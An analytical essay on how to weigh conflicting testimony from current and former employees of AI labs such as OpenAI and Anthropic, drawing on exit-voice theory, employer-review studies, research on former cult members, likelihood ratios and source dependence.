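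Suppose former employees at various labs make 100 true accusations and 100 false ones. Decisive evidence emerges for 10 of the true accusations and against only 1 of the false ones. Someone who looked only at the settled cases would find the former employees right in 10 out of 11, even though half of all their accusations were false.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction. OpenAI's exit agreements kept some people from making accusations, and outsiders can't know how many of the unmade accusations would have proved true.

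## Why do current and former staff describe the same lab differently?

People who have worked at the same lab can all be honest and still disagree in a predictable way, with those who stayed praising it and those who left criticizing it. Unhappy people are more likely to leave (selection), people in different jobs see different things (position), former staff remember the lab as it used to be (time), and both groups have reasons to stress some facts over others (incentives). Each cause leaves different evidence, so outsiders can sometimes work out which is responsible.

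### The twelve former employees and Todor Markov

All four causes could have shaped the brief that twelve former OpenAI employees offered a federal court in April 2025. They wanted the court to stop OpenAI from giving up its nonprofit structure. One of them, the researcher Todor Markov, added a three-page declaration in which he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about the exit agreements. Markov reasoned that Altman was therefore probably lying about other important things too, including OpenAI's commitment to its charter. He had come to see the charter as "a smoke screen" that drew in idealistic people without restraining the company.

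Markov's accusation about the exit agreements concerns something he experienced as an employee. His accusation about the charter is partly an inference from the first, so the two shouldn't count as separate observations. If Altman hadn't known about the agreements, that would undermine the first accusation and much of the case for the second.

Markov worked at Anthropic by then, and OpenAI mentioned in its reply to the brief that some signers had gone there. But he told Goldman in a direct message that he stood to lose "a lot of money" if Musk won, because a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI equity.

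The judge refused to accept the brief. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes her explanation that the brief "contains factual assertions" and would not help with the legal issues. She was deciding whether to dismiss the case, and at that stage a court normally considers whether the claims would be legally valid if the alleged facts were true. Her refusal is therefore not evidence of whether Markov was right.

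### Why the most critical people may leave first

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the economist's classic account of what people do when an organisation disappoints them. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). An employee's choice depends on how good her alternatives are and whether she thinks complaining will work. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes her put off leaving and try harder to change things first.

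Hirschman noticed that exit can weaken voice. The people who care most about quality are often the first to notice a decline and leave, and they would also have complained most effectively. He developed the idea while trying to explain why Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though they had to compete with trucks. The customers most likely to complain had switched to the roads, so the railway's managers heard less from them.

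A lab could lose its critics in the same way. A safety researcher who sees that her lab has halved its testing time can probably get a job at a rival, while a colleague in payroll may never hear about the tests. Once several such researchers have gone, managers receive fewer complaints and may think the problem is solved.

Hirschman also discussed organisations whose output affects people after they leave. A parent who moves her child to a private school still has to live among people educated at the public one, so her choice is whether to complain from inside or outside. This fits AI researchers unusually well. If Coxon is right about the danger, resigning from Anthropic did nothing to protect him from it, and he had as much reason to keep talking about AI companies as before.

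The same reasoning gives some critics a motive to stay. Hirschman observed that officials who opposed the Vietnam War could persuade themselves to stay because policy might get even worse if they resigned. Marks gave a more hopeful version of this argument for his safety work at Anthropic. A lab's current staff may therefore include some of the people who worry about it most, which weakens the usual pattern in which discontented employees leave and contented ones remain.

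### How a workforce becomes more uniform

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider looked at hiring as well as departures in *The People Make the Place* (1987). His model has three steps:

1. **Attraction.** People apply to organisations that seem to suit their interests and values.
2. **Selection.** The organisation hires the applicants it thinks will fit in. (Schneider used "selection" only for hiring.)
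3. **Attrition.** Those who turn out not to fit tend to leave.

As an organisation repeats these steps, its people become more alike. Schneider thought this could become dangerous, because a very uniform workforce may fail to notice changes in the world around it.

At OpenAI, the first step seems to have brought in people who later became critics. According to The Decoder, the twelve former employees said the company had used its nonprofit structure to recruit people concerned about safety, and that some had turned down Google or Anthropic because of it. If so, OpenAI's promise to put humanity before shareholders had attracted an unusually large number of people who would be upset if it changed that structure.

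The third step was under way by 2024. Kokotajlo estimated that the group working on AGI safety had shrunk from about 30 people to 16. He told Goldman that nobody had coordinated this and that it was "just people sort of individually giving up". Markov was among those who had left.

A made-up lab shows how much departures alone can make the views of current and former staff differ. It has 100 employees, of whom 60 approve of its safety practices and 40 disapprove. Each year 5 percent of the approvers and 30 percent of the critics leave. Nobody changes their mind, the lab hires no one, and its safety practices stay the same.

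After three years, about 51 approvers and 14 critics remain, while 9 approvers and 26 critics have left. A reporter who questioned everyone would find that nearly four in five current staff approve and about three quarters of former staff disapprove. If the lab then fills its 35 vacancies with people who applied because they liked what they had heard, 32 of them approvers and 3 critics, approval among current staff rises from 60 percent at the start to 83 percent, even though the lab hasn't become any safer.

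This kind of selection makes current staff sound too favourable and former staff too critical, but the size of the effect depends on the group. Losing 14 of 30 people could greatly change opinion among OpenAI's safety researchers. But 14 people are less than 2 percent of a company of 770, so even if all of them were critics, their departure would hardly affect a vote of the whole staff.

Those who stay may also change their minds. Kokotajlo warned of groupthink at OpenAI, where he thought the majority's opinion and people's incentives shaped "what's considered a reasonable view". Unlike selection, this requires people's opinions to change. A researcher could tell the two apart by questioning the same employees every year, even after they left. If only selection were at work, each person's answers would stay the same. In the made-up lab, the original 100 employees would still split 60 to 40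 after three years, even though the current staff no longer did.

### Most people say nothing

Most former staff never make a public statement, so even a complete list of critics who left would not tell us what former staff think. In *Moving Out*, Chryssides makes this point about people who leave new religious movements. The angry ex-member who writes and gives interviews gets most of the attention but is only one of several types.

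Employer reviews show how much it can matter who chooses to speak. *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, by Marinescu, Klein and colleagues, draws partly on data from Glassdoor, where people anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars. After reading a few items, visitors must contribute something themselves to see more. The researchers compared reviews written under this rule with voluntary ones, using 188,623 American reviews from 2013 to 2016.

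The volunteers gave more extreme ratings. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups, volunteers were 1.4 percentage points more likely to give one star and 4.3 points more likely to give five. Their average rating was only 0.035 stars higher, because the extra praise and criticism largely cancelled out. But the differences in ratings still changed the ranking of some industries. Consulting ranked above advertising and marketing among the prompted reviewers and below it among the volunteers.

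The prompted reviewers had also chosen to use Glassdoor, so the researchers ran an experiment with 639 online workers. They told some that they had to rate their main employer to be paid for the study, and gave others a choice. Nobody in the first group refused. Among people given a choice and no extra reward, 66.7 percent wrote a review. Their ratings leaned more negative than those of people who had to answer, but the difference between the two distributions fell just short of statistical significance. An extra 15 cents raised participation to 83.9 percent, and the researchers could no longer detect a bias.

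The Glassdoor sample covered only people's current employers, so it doesn't show how current and former staff differ. It is more useful as a warning that volunteers from either group may be unrepresentative. Writing an anonymous review takes a few minutes, while people who publicly criticise a lab can lose friends and money, so mild opinions are presumably even rarer among people who speak publicly about AI companies than among Glassdoor reviewers. The direction of the bias is unclear, though, because volunteers went to both extremes on Glassdoor but leaned negative in the experiment. The researchers suggest that some employers encourage staff to post praise on Glassdoor, which employers couldn't do in the experiment.

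Cross-examination is the closest thing to a compulsory review of an AI lab. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned Campbell, she compared OpenAI favourably with xAI, which she might never have done unprompted. Still, lawyers choose the witnesses, so a trial reduces the bias in what witnesses choose to mention but not in who testifies.

### People in different jobs see different things

A person's position in a lab can make their account of it more favorable or more critical. A researcher who runs safety tests will hear about the ones that went wrong, but she will also know about a dangerous feature that her team quietly stopped. An engineer elsewhere in the company may know about neither.

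Some teams lose more people than others, so a difference between jobs can easily look like a difference between current and former staff. Most of the twelve who signed the brief had worked on AI safety, alignment or policy. If we compare them with the product engineers who still work at OpenAI, we may be measuring the difference between safety work and product work. Comparing people who had the same job at about the same time would be better. If current and former safety researchers agree with each other and disagree with the product engineers, then people's jobs explain more of the disagreement than whether they have left.

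Research on employer reviews gives some support to the idea that people know different things depending on their jobs. *What Do Employees Know* (Huang, Li and Stanimir Markov, not the former OpenAI researcher, 2019) found that what employees disclosed online differed systematically with their responsibilities and other attributes. The paper also found that employees' average view of their company's outlook predicted bad news better than good news. But it studied events that affect a company's finances, and an employee who can tell that sales are falling may not know whether a model is safe. The finding therefore doesn't show that a lab's staff are more reliable when they warn about safety than when they reassure.

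Differences in position don't explain every dispute. According to Futurism, Altman said at an all-hands meeting, which a whole company can attend, that he had not known about the punitive exit clause. If Markov thought this denial was a lie and a colleague in the same room thought it was an honest mistake, they were judging the same words differently.

### Former staff remember an earlier company

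An employee's direct knowledge of a lab ends when she leaves. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, so when he joined the brief a year later, he could not have seen whether its safety reviews had improved or worsened since. Former staff will judge a lab too harshly if it has improved since they left and too kindly if it has declined. Daniel Ziegler's favourable memories of OpenAI, for example, end in 2021.

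Readers can check whether two accounts describe different periods by finding out when the events took place, which may be long before anyone described them publicly. They can also compare people who left in different years. Suppose people who left in 2021 describe an open lab and people who left in 2024 describe a secretive one. If messages employees wrote in each of those years match the descriptions, the lab probably changed, and both groups can be right.

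Green, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourced employer reviews and stock returns*, compare current and former employees' reviews directly, which few studies do. They used more than one million Glassdoor reviews from 2008 to 2016 and measured the change in each company's average rating every quarter. They then calculated what an investor would have earned over the next three months by buying shares in the fifth of companies whose ratings had risen most and betting against the fifth whose ratings had fallen most.

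After adjustment for four common patterns in stock returns, this strategy earned 0.88 percent a month using current employees' ratings and 0.28 percent using former employees' ratings. The second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Green and colleagues had expected this difference, because current employees are more likely to see valuable information while it is still new. When they gave larger companies more weight, the strategy earned 0.52 percent with current employees' ratings and lost 0.24 percent with former employees' ratings.

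This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a significant result for one group and an insignificant result for another don't establish that the groups differ. The reported statistics imply a standard error of about 0.30 percentage points for current employees and 0.45 for former ones. If the two estimates were independent, the gap of 0.60 points would have a standard error of about 0.54, so it could easily be due to chance. Other work on Glassdoor ratings has found the opposite relationship, with better returns at companies whose ratings were falling.

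Even if the gap is real, it is about forecasting. A former employee is badly placed to predict how her old company will do next quarter, but this is no reason to doubt her account of a meeting she attended two years ago. In the disputes about Altman, people mostly wanted to know what he had said and done. Outsiders have more reason to prefer a current employee's account when they want to know whether OpenAI is testing its next model properly.

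Green and colleagues also compared reviewers who worked in the same state as their company's headquarters with those who worked elsewhere. The two groups' ratings predicted returns about equally well when every company counted the same (0.92 against 0.85 percent a month). When larger companies got more weight, only the ratings from the headquarters state predicted returns. Working near the centre of a company may therefore matter as well as being employed there, though it may not help someone judge safety even if it helps her predict profits.

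### Reasons to praise, criticise or keep quiet

Besides protecting the value of their shares, current staff want promotions and good relations with colleagues. These reasons to speak kindly of their employer don't entirely disappear when they write anonymously. *Do Employees Have Useful Information About Firms' ESG Practices*, a study of 10.4 million Glassdoor reviews, raises the possibility that staff embellish a company's record on environmental and social matters because their prospects depend on its reputation.

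Former staff have more mixed incentives. Someone who has joined a competitor may benefit if her old company does badly, and someone who gave up a good job may want to believe that she had to. But any equity they kept and any exit agreement they signed discourage them from criticizing the lab. As a group they could therefore be biased in either direction, so we have to look at what each of them stood to gain.

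Markov's OpenAI equity gave him a reason to want Musk to lose, but his job at Anthropic gave him a reason to want OpenAI to look untrustworthy. He didn't say how much equity he had, and he described it in a message to a reporter, not under oath. He would also have lost the money only if Musk won, and one declaration among many court papers was unlikely to decide the case. His financial risk makes greed a less likely motive, but it is not strong evidence that his accusations were true.

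When he formed this opinion matters more. He says the row over the exit agreements in May 2024 convinced him that Altman had lied. He seems to have still been at OpenAI then, in which case he didn't adopt the opinion to please a new employer. But he wrote this account a year later, and a message to a colleague from that May would be better evidence.

A person who has spoken both before and after leaving is useful for the same reason. Selection can't explain why one person's story changed. Murati signed the petition in 2023 and criticised Altman under oath in 2026, after she had left. She had already complained about him to the board before the petition, so her opinion may have changed much less than what she was willing to say in public.

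### The dispute over people who leave religious groups

Sociologists of religion have been arguing since the late 1970s about whether to believe people who leave controversial groups. *The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members* (Kent and Swanson, 2017) describes how several prominent scholars came to treat former members as unreliable. In 1979 David Bromley, Anson Shupe and J. D. Ventimiglia called former members' accusations "atrocity stories" and wrote that it was "not of importance" whether they were true. They wanted to study how such stories turned the public against a group. By the early 1990s Bryan Wilson, a leading figure in the field, was urging researchers and courts to avoid former members' testimony altogether.

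The scholars had a reason for their suspicion. During the 1970s, worried parents hired "deprogrammers" to get their adult children out of these groups, sometimes by force. In March 1975, the parents of Linda Epstein, a 19-year-old Hare Krishna, tricked her into a hotel room where a deprogrammer was waiting. After three nights, she signed a prepared statement saying she would have killed her parents if the movement's leaders had ordered it. She rejoined in December and later said she had signed under duress. Anyone surveying former members in the summer of 1975 would have counted her as a hostile one.

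This doesn't justify ignoring former members who left freely. Kent and Swanson point to Ann-Eliza Young, who left Mormonism and her marriage to its leader, Brigham Young, and published a hostile memoir in 1875. Modern historians still cite her, and one agrees with her that Brigham Young's scheme for migrants to cross the country with handcarts, on which at least 220 people died in 1856, was a terrible blunder. But *Awful Disclosures*, a notorious 1836 book about a convent, was fiction that passed for a former member's memoir. The November 2023 letter from supposed former OpenAI employees also warrants caution, because it was anonymous.

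Kent and Swanson also examined two court cases in which former members faced current ones. They concluded that most of what the former members said was credible and that current members often lied. Two cases can't establish a general rule, and the journal that published the study belongs to an association founded out of concern about cults. But they ask only that researchers check both sides' claims, because either side may be biased or accurate.

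According to Langone, in *The Two "Camps" of Cultic Studies*, the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki was the first to study empirically how far former members' accounts of religious groups were based on fact, in 1996. Langone ran an organisation critical of cults, so he is a party to the dispute. The title of Zablocki's conference paper, which Surf Wiki lists as "Reliability and validity of apostate accounts in the study of religious communities", names two standards. In research of this kind, an account is reliable if the witness gives it consistently, and valid if it matches what happened. A former employee who tells the same story about her manager in 2024 and 2026 gives a reliable account, but it may not be valid, because she could have misunderstood him from the beginning.

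The strongest reason for doubting former members of religious groups mostly doesn't apply to former staff of AI labs. Deprogrammers pressed people to denounce the group they had left, whereas OpenAI used exit agreements to press departing staff not to criticise the company. But we should also hesitate to apply Kent and Swanson's finding about current members to a lab's current staff, because someone who believes her group offers the only path to salvation has a much stronger motive to lie for it than an engineer who could work for a competitor.

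One lesson about loyalty probably does carry over. Langone quotes Eileen Barker, a sociologist on the more sympathetic side, who admitted in 1995 that she and her colleagues had sometimes withheld damaging information about religious movements because they feared others would use it to justify deprogramming. The more they felt critics were saying false things about a movement, the less willing they were to publish true criticisms of it. Similarly, a lab researcher who believes journalists exaggerate her company's failures may keep a real one to herself, without any thought of her equity.

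Barker also used a method that avoids some of these problems. Barker (2011) recalls that when she studied the Unification Church in Britain, she obtained a complete list of its members and chose people at random for interviews that usually lasted eight hours or more. This meant she did not have to rely on whoever was keenest to talk, but a list of current members leaves out everyone who has already left.

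A similar study of OpenAI could take a list of everyone who worked there in November 2023, draw names at random and interview those people wherever they work now. The researchers would have to get the list from the company or from someone willing to leak it. They would also have to promise anonymity to people who may own millions of dollars' worth of shares, and some would still refuse to answer.

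## How much should the number of insiders on each side count?

If researchers interviewed OpenAI's staff at random, each extra interview would add information, but in a public dispute, the hundredth person to speak on one side may add almost none. Simple probability shows when the number of speakers matters.

### What one statement is worth

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in five chance that a lab skipped a safety test, or odds of 1 to 4. She then learns something that is eight times more probable if the lab did skip it. She multiplies her odds by eight and gets 8 to 4, or a probability of about 67 percent. A ratio of 1 would leave her odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 would lower them.

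Suppose a lab's safety testing may have a serious fault that only 5 percent of the staff could see. A reporter picks an employee at random, who honestly says, "I saw nothing." Every honest employee would say this if there were no fault, and 95 percent would still say it if there were one. The likelihood ratio for the fault is therefore 0.95, so the reporter has learned very little.

But many weak pieces of evidence can together be strong. If twenty employees chosen independently all say they saw nothing, the ratio is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 0.36. With a hundred employees it is about 0.006. A reporter who started at even odds would put the chance of a fault at about 26 percent after twenty interviews and below 1 percent after a hundred. So it would be wrong to ignore reassurance from current staff just because most of them don't work on safety.

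This only works if the reporter picks the employees. If nobody who speaks was in a position to see the fault, they would all say "I saw nothing" whether or not it existed, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for each of them and still 1 for 700 of them together. Dishonesty also weakens the evidence. If half of those who saw the fault would hide it, a hundred random interviews in which nobody reports it give a ratio of about 0.08 instead of 0.006.

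It is more efficient to ask people who were likely to notice the fault. Suppose a member of the testing team would notice it and admit it 80 percent of the time. If she says she saw nothing, her statement has a likelihood ratio of 0.2. If a teammate independently says the same, their combined ratio is 0.04. The reporter would need the same answer from about 63 randomly chosen employees for equally strong evidence.

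### Witnesses who are not independent

We can multiply likelihood ratios like this only if the statements are independent, meaning that once we know the truth, one person's statement doesn't help us predict the next person's. Source dependence is the degree to which statements share a cause and so carry less information than independent ones.

In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann (2003) give a simple model of a partly reliable witness. She reports a claim with probability *p* if it is true and with a lower probability *q* if it is false, so her report has a likelihood ratio of *p*/*q*. Her report would be no evidence either way if *p* and *q* were equal, and we could believe it outright if *q* were zero, because she would never report a false claim.

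A murder case illustrates why independence matters. One witness says the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. These reports fit together well, which would normally make the story more credible. It doesn't if the witnesses met beforehand to invent the story, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them reported what they inferred from it.

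Former staff can easily give this second type of testimony. Markov, who signed the 2025 brief, inferred from the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements that Altman was probably lying about the charter too. If ten of his former colleagues had drawn the same inference, outsiders would have eleven people's opinions about the charter, all based on one event.

*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes three forms of dependence: sources may share evidence, confer with each other, or have a common background that affects their reliability. All three usually apply to employees of one lab. They read the same announcements and talk in the same chats, and *Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2018) mentions working in the same organisation as an example of a common background. If managers have misled one employee about the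 safety reviews, they have probably misled her colleagues as well.

A small example shows how much information is lost when two reports share a source. Pilditch and colleagues imagine two friends who each say there will be a storm tomorrow. Weather forecasts are right 80 percent of the time, and each friend passes on a forecast correctly 80 percent of the time. If you start out thinking a storm is 50 percent likely, the first friend's report raises that to 68 percent. The second raises it to 82 percent if the friends heard different forecasts, but only to 76 percent if they heard the same one.

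The gap grows as you ask more friends. Ten friends with ten separate forecasts would make you more than 99.9 percent confident. If they had all heard the same forecast, you could never be more than 80 percent confident, however many you asked, because that forecast is wrong one time in five.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting large majorities is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose the members of a group judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right. Then the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each person is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is right about 65 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent of the time.

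The theorem needs independence because a large group's accuracy comes from its members' separate mistakes cancelling out. If they all make the same mistake for the same reason, it doesn't cancel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that a secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes but doesn't solve this problem, because they may still have heard the same misleading witness or sat in the same hot room.

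Dietrich and List (2004) showed in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that as such a jury grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, and goes no higher. When OpenAI's staff signed the petition in November 2023, the board had given them one sentence about Altman's lack of candour. Even if all 770 had voted in secret on whether he had been candid with the directors, most of them would have been interpreting that sentence. Outsiders would have learned how the staff read it, but little more about what Altman had told the board.

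Adding people who know less can make a majority less reliable. Suppose three employees who ran a lab's safety reviews independently judge whether the reviews were adequate, and each is right 90 percent of the time. Their majority is right about 97 percent of the time. If two colleagues from other departments also vote, but only guess, the majority of five is right about 92 percent of the time, because a head count gives their guesses the same weight as the reviewers' judgements. Likelihood ratios avoid this problem, since a guess has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the result.

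### Is the petition 747 pieces of evidence or one?

Made-up numbers can show how much depends on whether employees signed independently. Suppose an OpenAI employee who trusted Altman had a 95 percent chance of signing the petition, and one who distrusted him but feared the company's collapse had an 85 percent chance. For simplicity, assume that either the whole staff trusted him or the whole staff distrusted him and feared collapse.

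Each signature then favours trust by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12 to 1. Each of the 23 missing names favours distrust by 0.15/0.05, or 3 to 1. If every employee decided independently, the combined ratio in favour of trust is (0.95/0.85)^747 × (0.05/0.15)^23, or about 10^25 to 1, which would be overwhelming evidence. But if the staff in effect made one decision together, the petition is a single piece of evidence with a ratio of about 1.1 to 1, which is almost worthless.

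Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, where every pair of *n* sources has the same correlation *r*, their average is as precise as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent sources. With a correlation of 0.2, OpenAI's 770 employees would count as about five independent sources. Even with a correlation of 0.01, they would count as only about 89.

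We can also imagine that the staff decided in groups, perhaps by team, and that every group signed:

| How employees decided | Likelihood ratio in favour of trust |
|---|---|
| All together | 1.1 to 1 |
| In 10 groups | 3 to 1 |
| In 50 groups | 260 to 1 |
| Each independently | 10^25 to 1 |

The truth is somewhere between the first row and the last. Employees clearly influenced each other as the number of signatures rose, but their judgments weren't entirely dependent on one another, since some had publicly supported Altman before there was a letter to sign.

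A timestamped list of signatures would narrow the range, because clusters soon after a manager's name would suggest a few group decisions. If most of the 23 missing names came from two or three teams, those teams probably decided together, and other teams may have done the same. Private messages from before the letter circulated would be better evidence still, because they would show what people thought before they knew what their colleagues were doing.

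Even this evidence wouldn't produce an exact figure. Pilditch and colleagues show why by adding a third friend, Danny, who has heard from the other two and tells you only his own conclusion. How much weight to give Danny depends partly on how well he allowed for the possibility that his friends had heard the same forecast. The paper's model can't work that out, because you have to supply it as an input. A late signer at OpenAI was in Danny's position. Her signature was partly a reaction to hundreds of others, and outsiders can't tell how much she allowed for those people copying one another.

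The result depends on the invented rates as much as on the assumption of independence. Suppose employees who feared collapse signed 96 percent of the time instead of 85 percent, which is plausible for people who thought they were about to lose their jobs and savings. If the signatures were fully independent, the same 747 would then favour distrust by about 15 to 1. A small change in a rate that nobody has measured can reverse the conclusion, because the calculation repeats any error 747 times.

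Even a ratio of 10^25 would show only that the staff trusted Altman. They were mostly relying on the same evidence about whether he deserved that trust.

### One observation against many assurances

Suppose a safety engineer says she watched her manager delete a failed test result, and we judge that we would be twenty times more likely to hear this if it had happened than if it hadn't. If 5 percent of her colleagues would also have known about the deletion, it would take 59 honest, randomly chosen colleagues saying they know nothing of it to return us to our estimate from before she spoke. A large number of colleagues can therefore outweigh one accuser. But 700 employees who had no access to the test results can't, however warmly they vouch for the manager, because everything they say about him could be true even if he deleted the result.

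Specific claims have another advantage when more than one person makes them. Suppose we know that a lab skipped the safety review for exactly one of its last 100 releases. Two former employees who have never met each claim to know which release it was. We give each of them a 50 percent chance of knowing and telling the truth, and assume they are guessing otherwise.

If two insiders both say that the release in question was one of the first 50 of 100, the probability that they are right rises from 50 to 90 percent. If both say that it was release 37, the probability rises from 1 to 99 percent. The second claim was much less likely at first, but we should end up more confident in it because two people who were guessing would hardly ever pick the same number. Philosophers call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, and *Testimony*, a chapter in Bovens and Hartmann's book on probability (2003),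 discusses it.

The odd claim becomes more credible than the vague one only when at least two witnesses make it. After one witness, we should be 75 percent confident in the vague claim and about 50 percent confident in release 37. The witnesses also have to be independent. If both had read "release 37" in the same news story, their agreement would not be evidence that the claim is true.

Murati's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo was specific enough to check. She named the model and said what Altman told her the legal department had decided, so Kwon could contradict or support her, and his message supported her. If a colleague had testified that Altman had always seemed honest, Kwon would have had no specific claim to check.

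### Disputes over what counts as responsible

The number of insiders on each side tells us much less when they disagree about whether their lab is acting responsibly. Condorcet's theorem assumes that the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. Some philosophers doubt that moral questions have such answers. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in politics the more common problem is that the question is ambiguous. For example, voters in a presidential election may be judging who would best promote the public good, or who would best satisfy what citizens want.

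The question "Is Anthropic acting responsibly?" is ambiguous in the same way. Coxon was mostly answering whether the company should be in the AI race, while Hubinger was defending how it behaves there. If 900 employees answered yes and 100 answered no, the totals would mix answers to both questions, and perhaps to several others.

Counting insiders is useful once people agree on the standard for judging a lab. For example, there is a correct answer to whether the lab finished every test that its own policy required before release, and many employees may have seen some of the evidence. Even without a shared standard, a count shows which values are common among people who know the technology well. But labs recruit people who broadly accept what they are doing, so if most of a lab's staff find its risks acceptable, that is partly because of whom it hired.

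### Could any testimony clear a lab?

A serious objection to discounting testimony because of incentives is that a critic's suspicion of a lab would no longer depend on evidence. Current staff own shares and want promotions, so the critic can explain away anything good they say about their employer. If employees of a careful lab say that it is careful, the critic will reply that they would have said so anyway, and no testimony could clear the lab.

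The critic is partly right. "Explaining away", as statisticians use the term, is sound reasoning. If your lawn is wet, you may suspect that someone left the sprinkler on. Learning that it rained should make you suspect this less, but it doesn't show that the sprinkler was off. Similarly, an employee's shares may explain why she praises her lab, and so make her praise weaker evidence, but they don't turn it into evidence that the lab is dangerous.

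Her praise is rarely worthless as evidence either. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes a model in which a witness is either reliable, and always right, or unreliable, and makes a given report with a fixed probability whatever the truth is. Suppose an employee has a 50 percent chance of being reliable, and will certainly praise her lab if she is unreliable. If the lab is safe, she is certain to praise it. If it is unsafe, she praises it only if she is unreliable, so the probability is 50 percent. Her praise therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the lab being safe, even though we assumed that every unreliable employee would praise it.

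More seriously, incentives make employees' statements depend on each other. Suppose one employee's praise favours the lab by 2 to 1. If ten employees were each reliable or unreliable independently, their combined praise would favour it by 2^10, or about 1,000 to 1. If owning shares in the lab makes either all of them unreliable or none of them, the ratio stays at 2 to 1. So the critic is right that the tenth employee's praise adds little to the first's, but wrong to conclude that the first's is worthless.

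If the critic treats complaints as evidence of danger, they also have to give a lab some credit when nobody complains. Suppose that over five years a whistleblower comes forward at 40 percent of dangerous labs and 10 percent of safe ones. A whistleblower then multiplies the odds that a lab is dangerous by 4, and the absence of one multiplies them by 60/90, or about 0.67, which is modest evidence in the lab's favour. Silence counts for less if exit agreements keep people quiet, because then dangerous labs would rarely produce a whistleblower either.

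Favourable testimony is more informative when an unreliable witness would have been unlikely to give it, for example because it is detailed enough to check. If an engineer writes that her team held back a release for three weeks in May after a failed test, colleagues or records could refute her, whereas anyone can write that a company takes safety seriously. Critics should meet the same standard. Leike's complaint about computing power met it, but his remark about "shiny products" did not.

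Access matters just as much. A safety team member who says the lab finished its tests deserves more weight than a salesperson who says the same, and critics also need to have been in a position to know. Toner described both what Altman had told the board and how he left Y Combinator, but she had direct access only to the first.

An employee who praises her lab in an anonymous survey can't expect a promotion for it, so her praise is stronger evidence than a public post would be. Anonymity also protects critics from retaliation. But it protects people who lie or who never worked at the company too, as readers of the unsigned letter from supposed former OpenAI employees had to consider. An outside organisation could avoid most of this problem by checking that each respondent works at the lab and then keeping the names secret.

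Finally, a statement counts for more if making it could harm the speaker, as Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence could have. However, people can also make sacrifices for false beliefs. Coxon showed that he was sincere by giving up his Anthropic equity, but that doesn't mean he was right about the end of the decade.

The rule about dependence applies to critics too. The twelve former OpenAI employees who offered a court a brief had all agreed on its text, so they shouldn't count as twelve separate witnesses to everything in it. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for Toner's, Murati's and Sutskever's accounts would exaggerate the case against Altman, because the three may have influenced one another's view of him.

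### Trusting people because they agree with you

When we don't know how reliable a witness is, we naturally judge her partly by what she says. If a stranger tells you that vaccines cause autism, you should probably trust her less. Merdes and colleagues describe a model that supports this within limits. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a lab is safe, gives an employee a 50 percent chance of being reliable, and expects an unreliable employee to call the lab safe 90 percent of the time. If the employee calls it safe, the reader's trust in her should fall from 50 to 25 percent, but his belief that the lab is safe should still rise from 30 to about 48 percent.

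A worse mistake is to count the same agreement repeatedly. *Interpretive Blindness* (Asher and Hunter, 2021) models a person who starts out 60 percent confident that a source is trustworthy. Each new statement seems four times as credible if the source is trustworthy as it does if the source isn't. Her confidence rises to 86 percent after one statement, 96 percent after two and 99 percent after three, even though she has checked none of them and the later ones may only repeat the first. Under further assumptions, she ends up giving no weight to anything that contradicts her source.

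A reader who follows former OpenAI staff could become certain that the company's current employees are protecting their shares, while a reader who follows current staff could become certain that those who left are bitter. Both may be revising their beliefs consistently as they read, but neither has learned anything about which group is more often right.

Checking how earlier claims turned out would help. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compares this strategy with judging sources by whether they say what one expected, and finds conditions in which no strategy helps. But few disputes between insiders at AI labs have been settled, and those that have are not a random sample. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither of the two leading models they examined shows how to work out a source's reliability from its testimony alone.

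Readers therefore have to rely mostly on facts they can find out without first deciding who is right, such as a witness's job, the detail she gives and what she stood to lose. They also have to apply the same tests to people who defend a lab and people who accuse one. Someone who discounts Hubinger's defence of Anthropic because the company pays him should remember that it was also paying Markov when he accused the head of a rival company of lying.

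## How do audiences weigh a large majority against a few dissenters?

No one appears to have published a study of how people judge conflicting testimony from insiders of one AI lab. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI and the companies that build it, but no published survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to ask whether people trust those companies' employees, or trust them more after they leave. Any guess about how a newspaper reader weighs 747 signatures against a handful of critics therefore has to rest on related research, including studies about coloured slides and prison guards.

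### What polls and message tests do cover

Ipsos questioned 1,277 American adults online for Reuters over four days ending on 20 September 2026, less than two weeks after Coxon resigned. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73 percent worried that AI companies had done too little to prevent serious harm. About 55 percent thought a slowdown would be good, and 13 percent thought it would be bad.

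These answers show distrust of the companies but don't measure what people think of the staff. A respondent who distrusts Anthropic might distrust Hubinger because he works there, or trust him because he admitted something awkward for his employer. The poll also shows no clear effect of Coxon's warning. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent, and if the August sample was about as large, a 3-point gap could easily be chance.

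Anthropic surveyed about forty times as many Americans (51,993) through the polling company YouGov. But it did so in November and December 2025, so the answers can't show how anyone reacted to Coxon.

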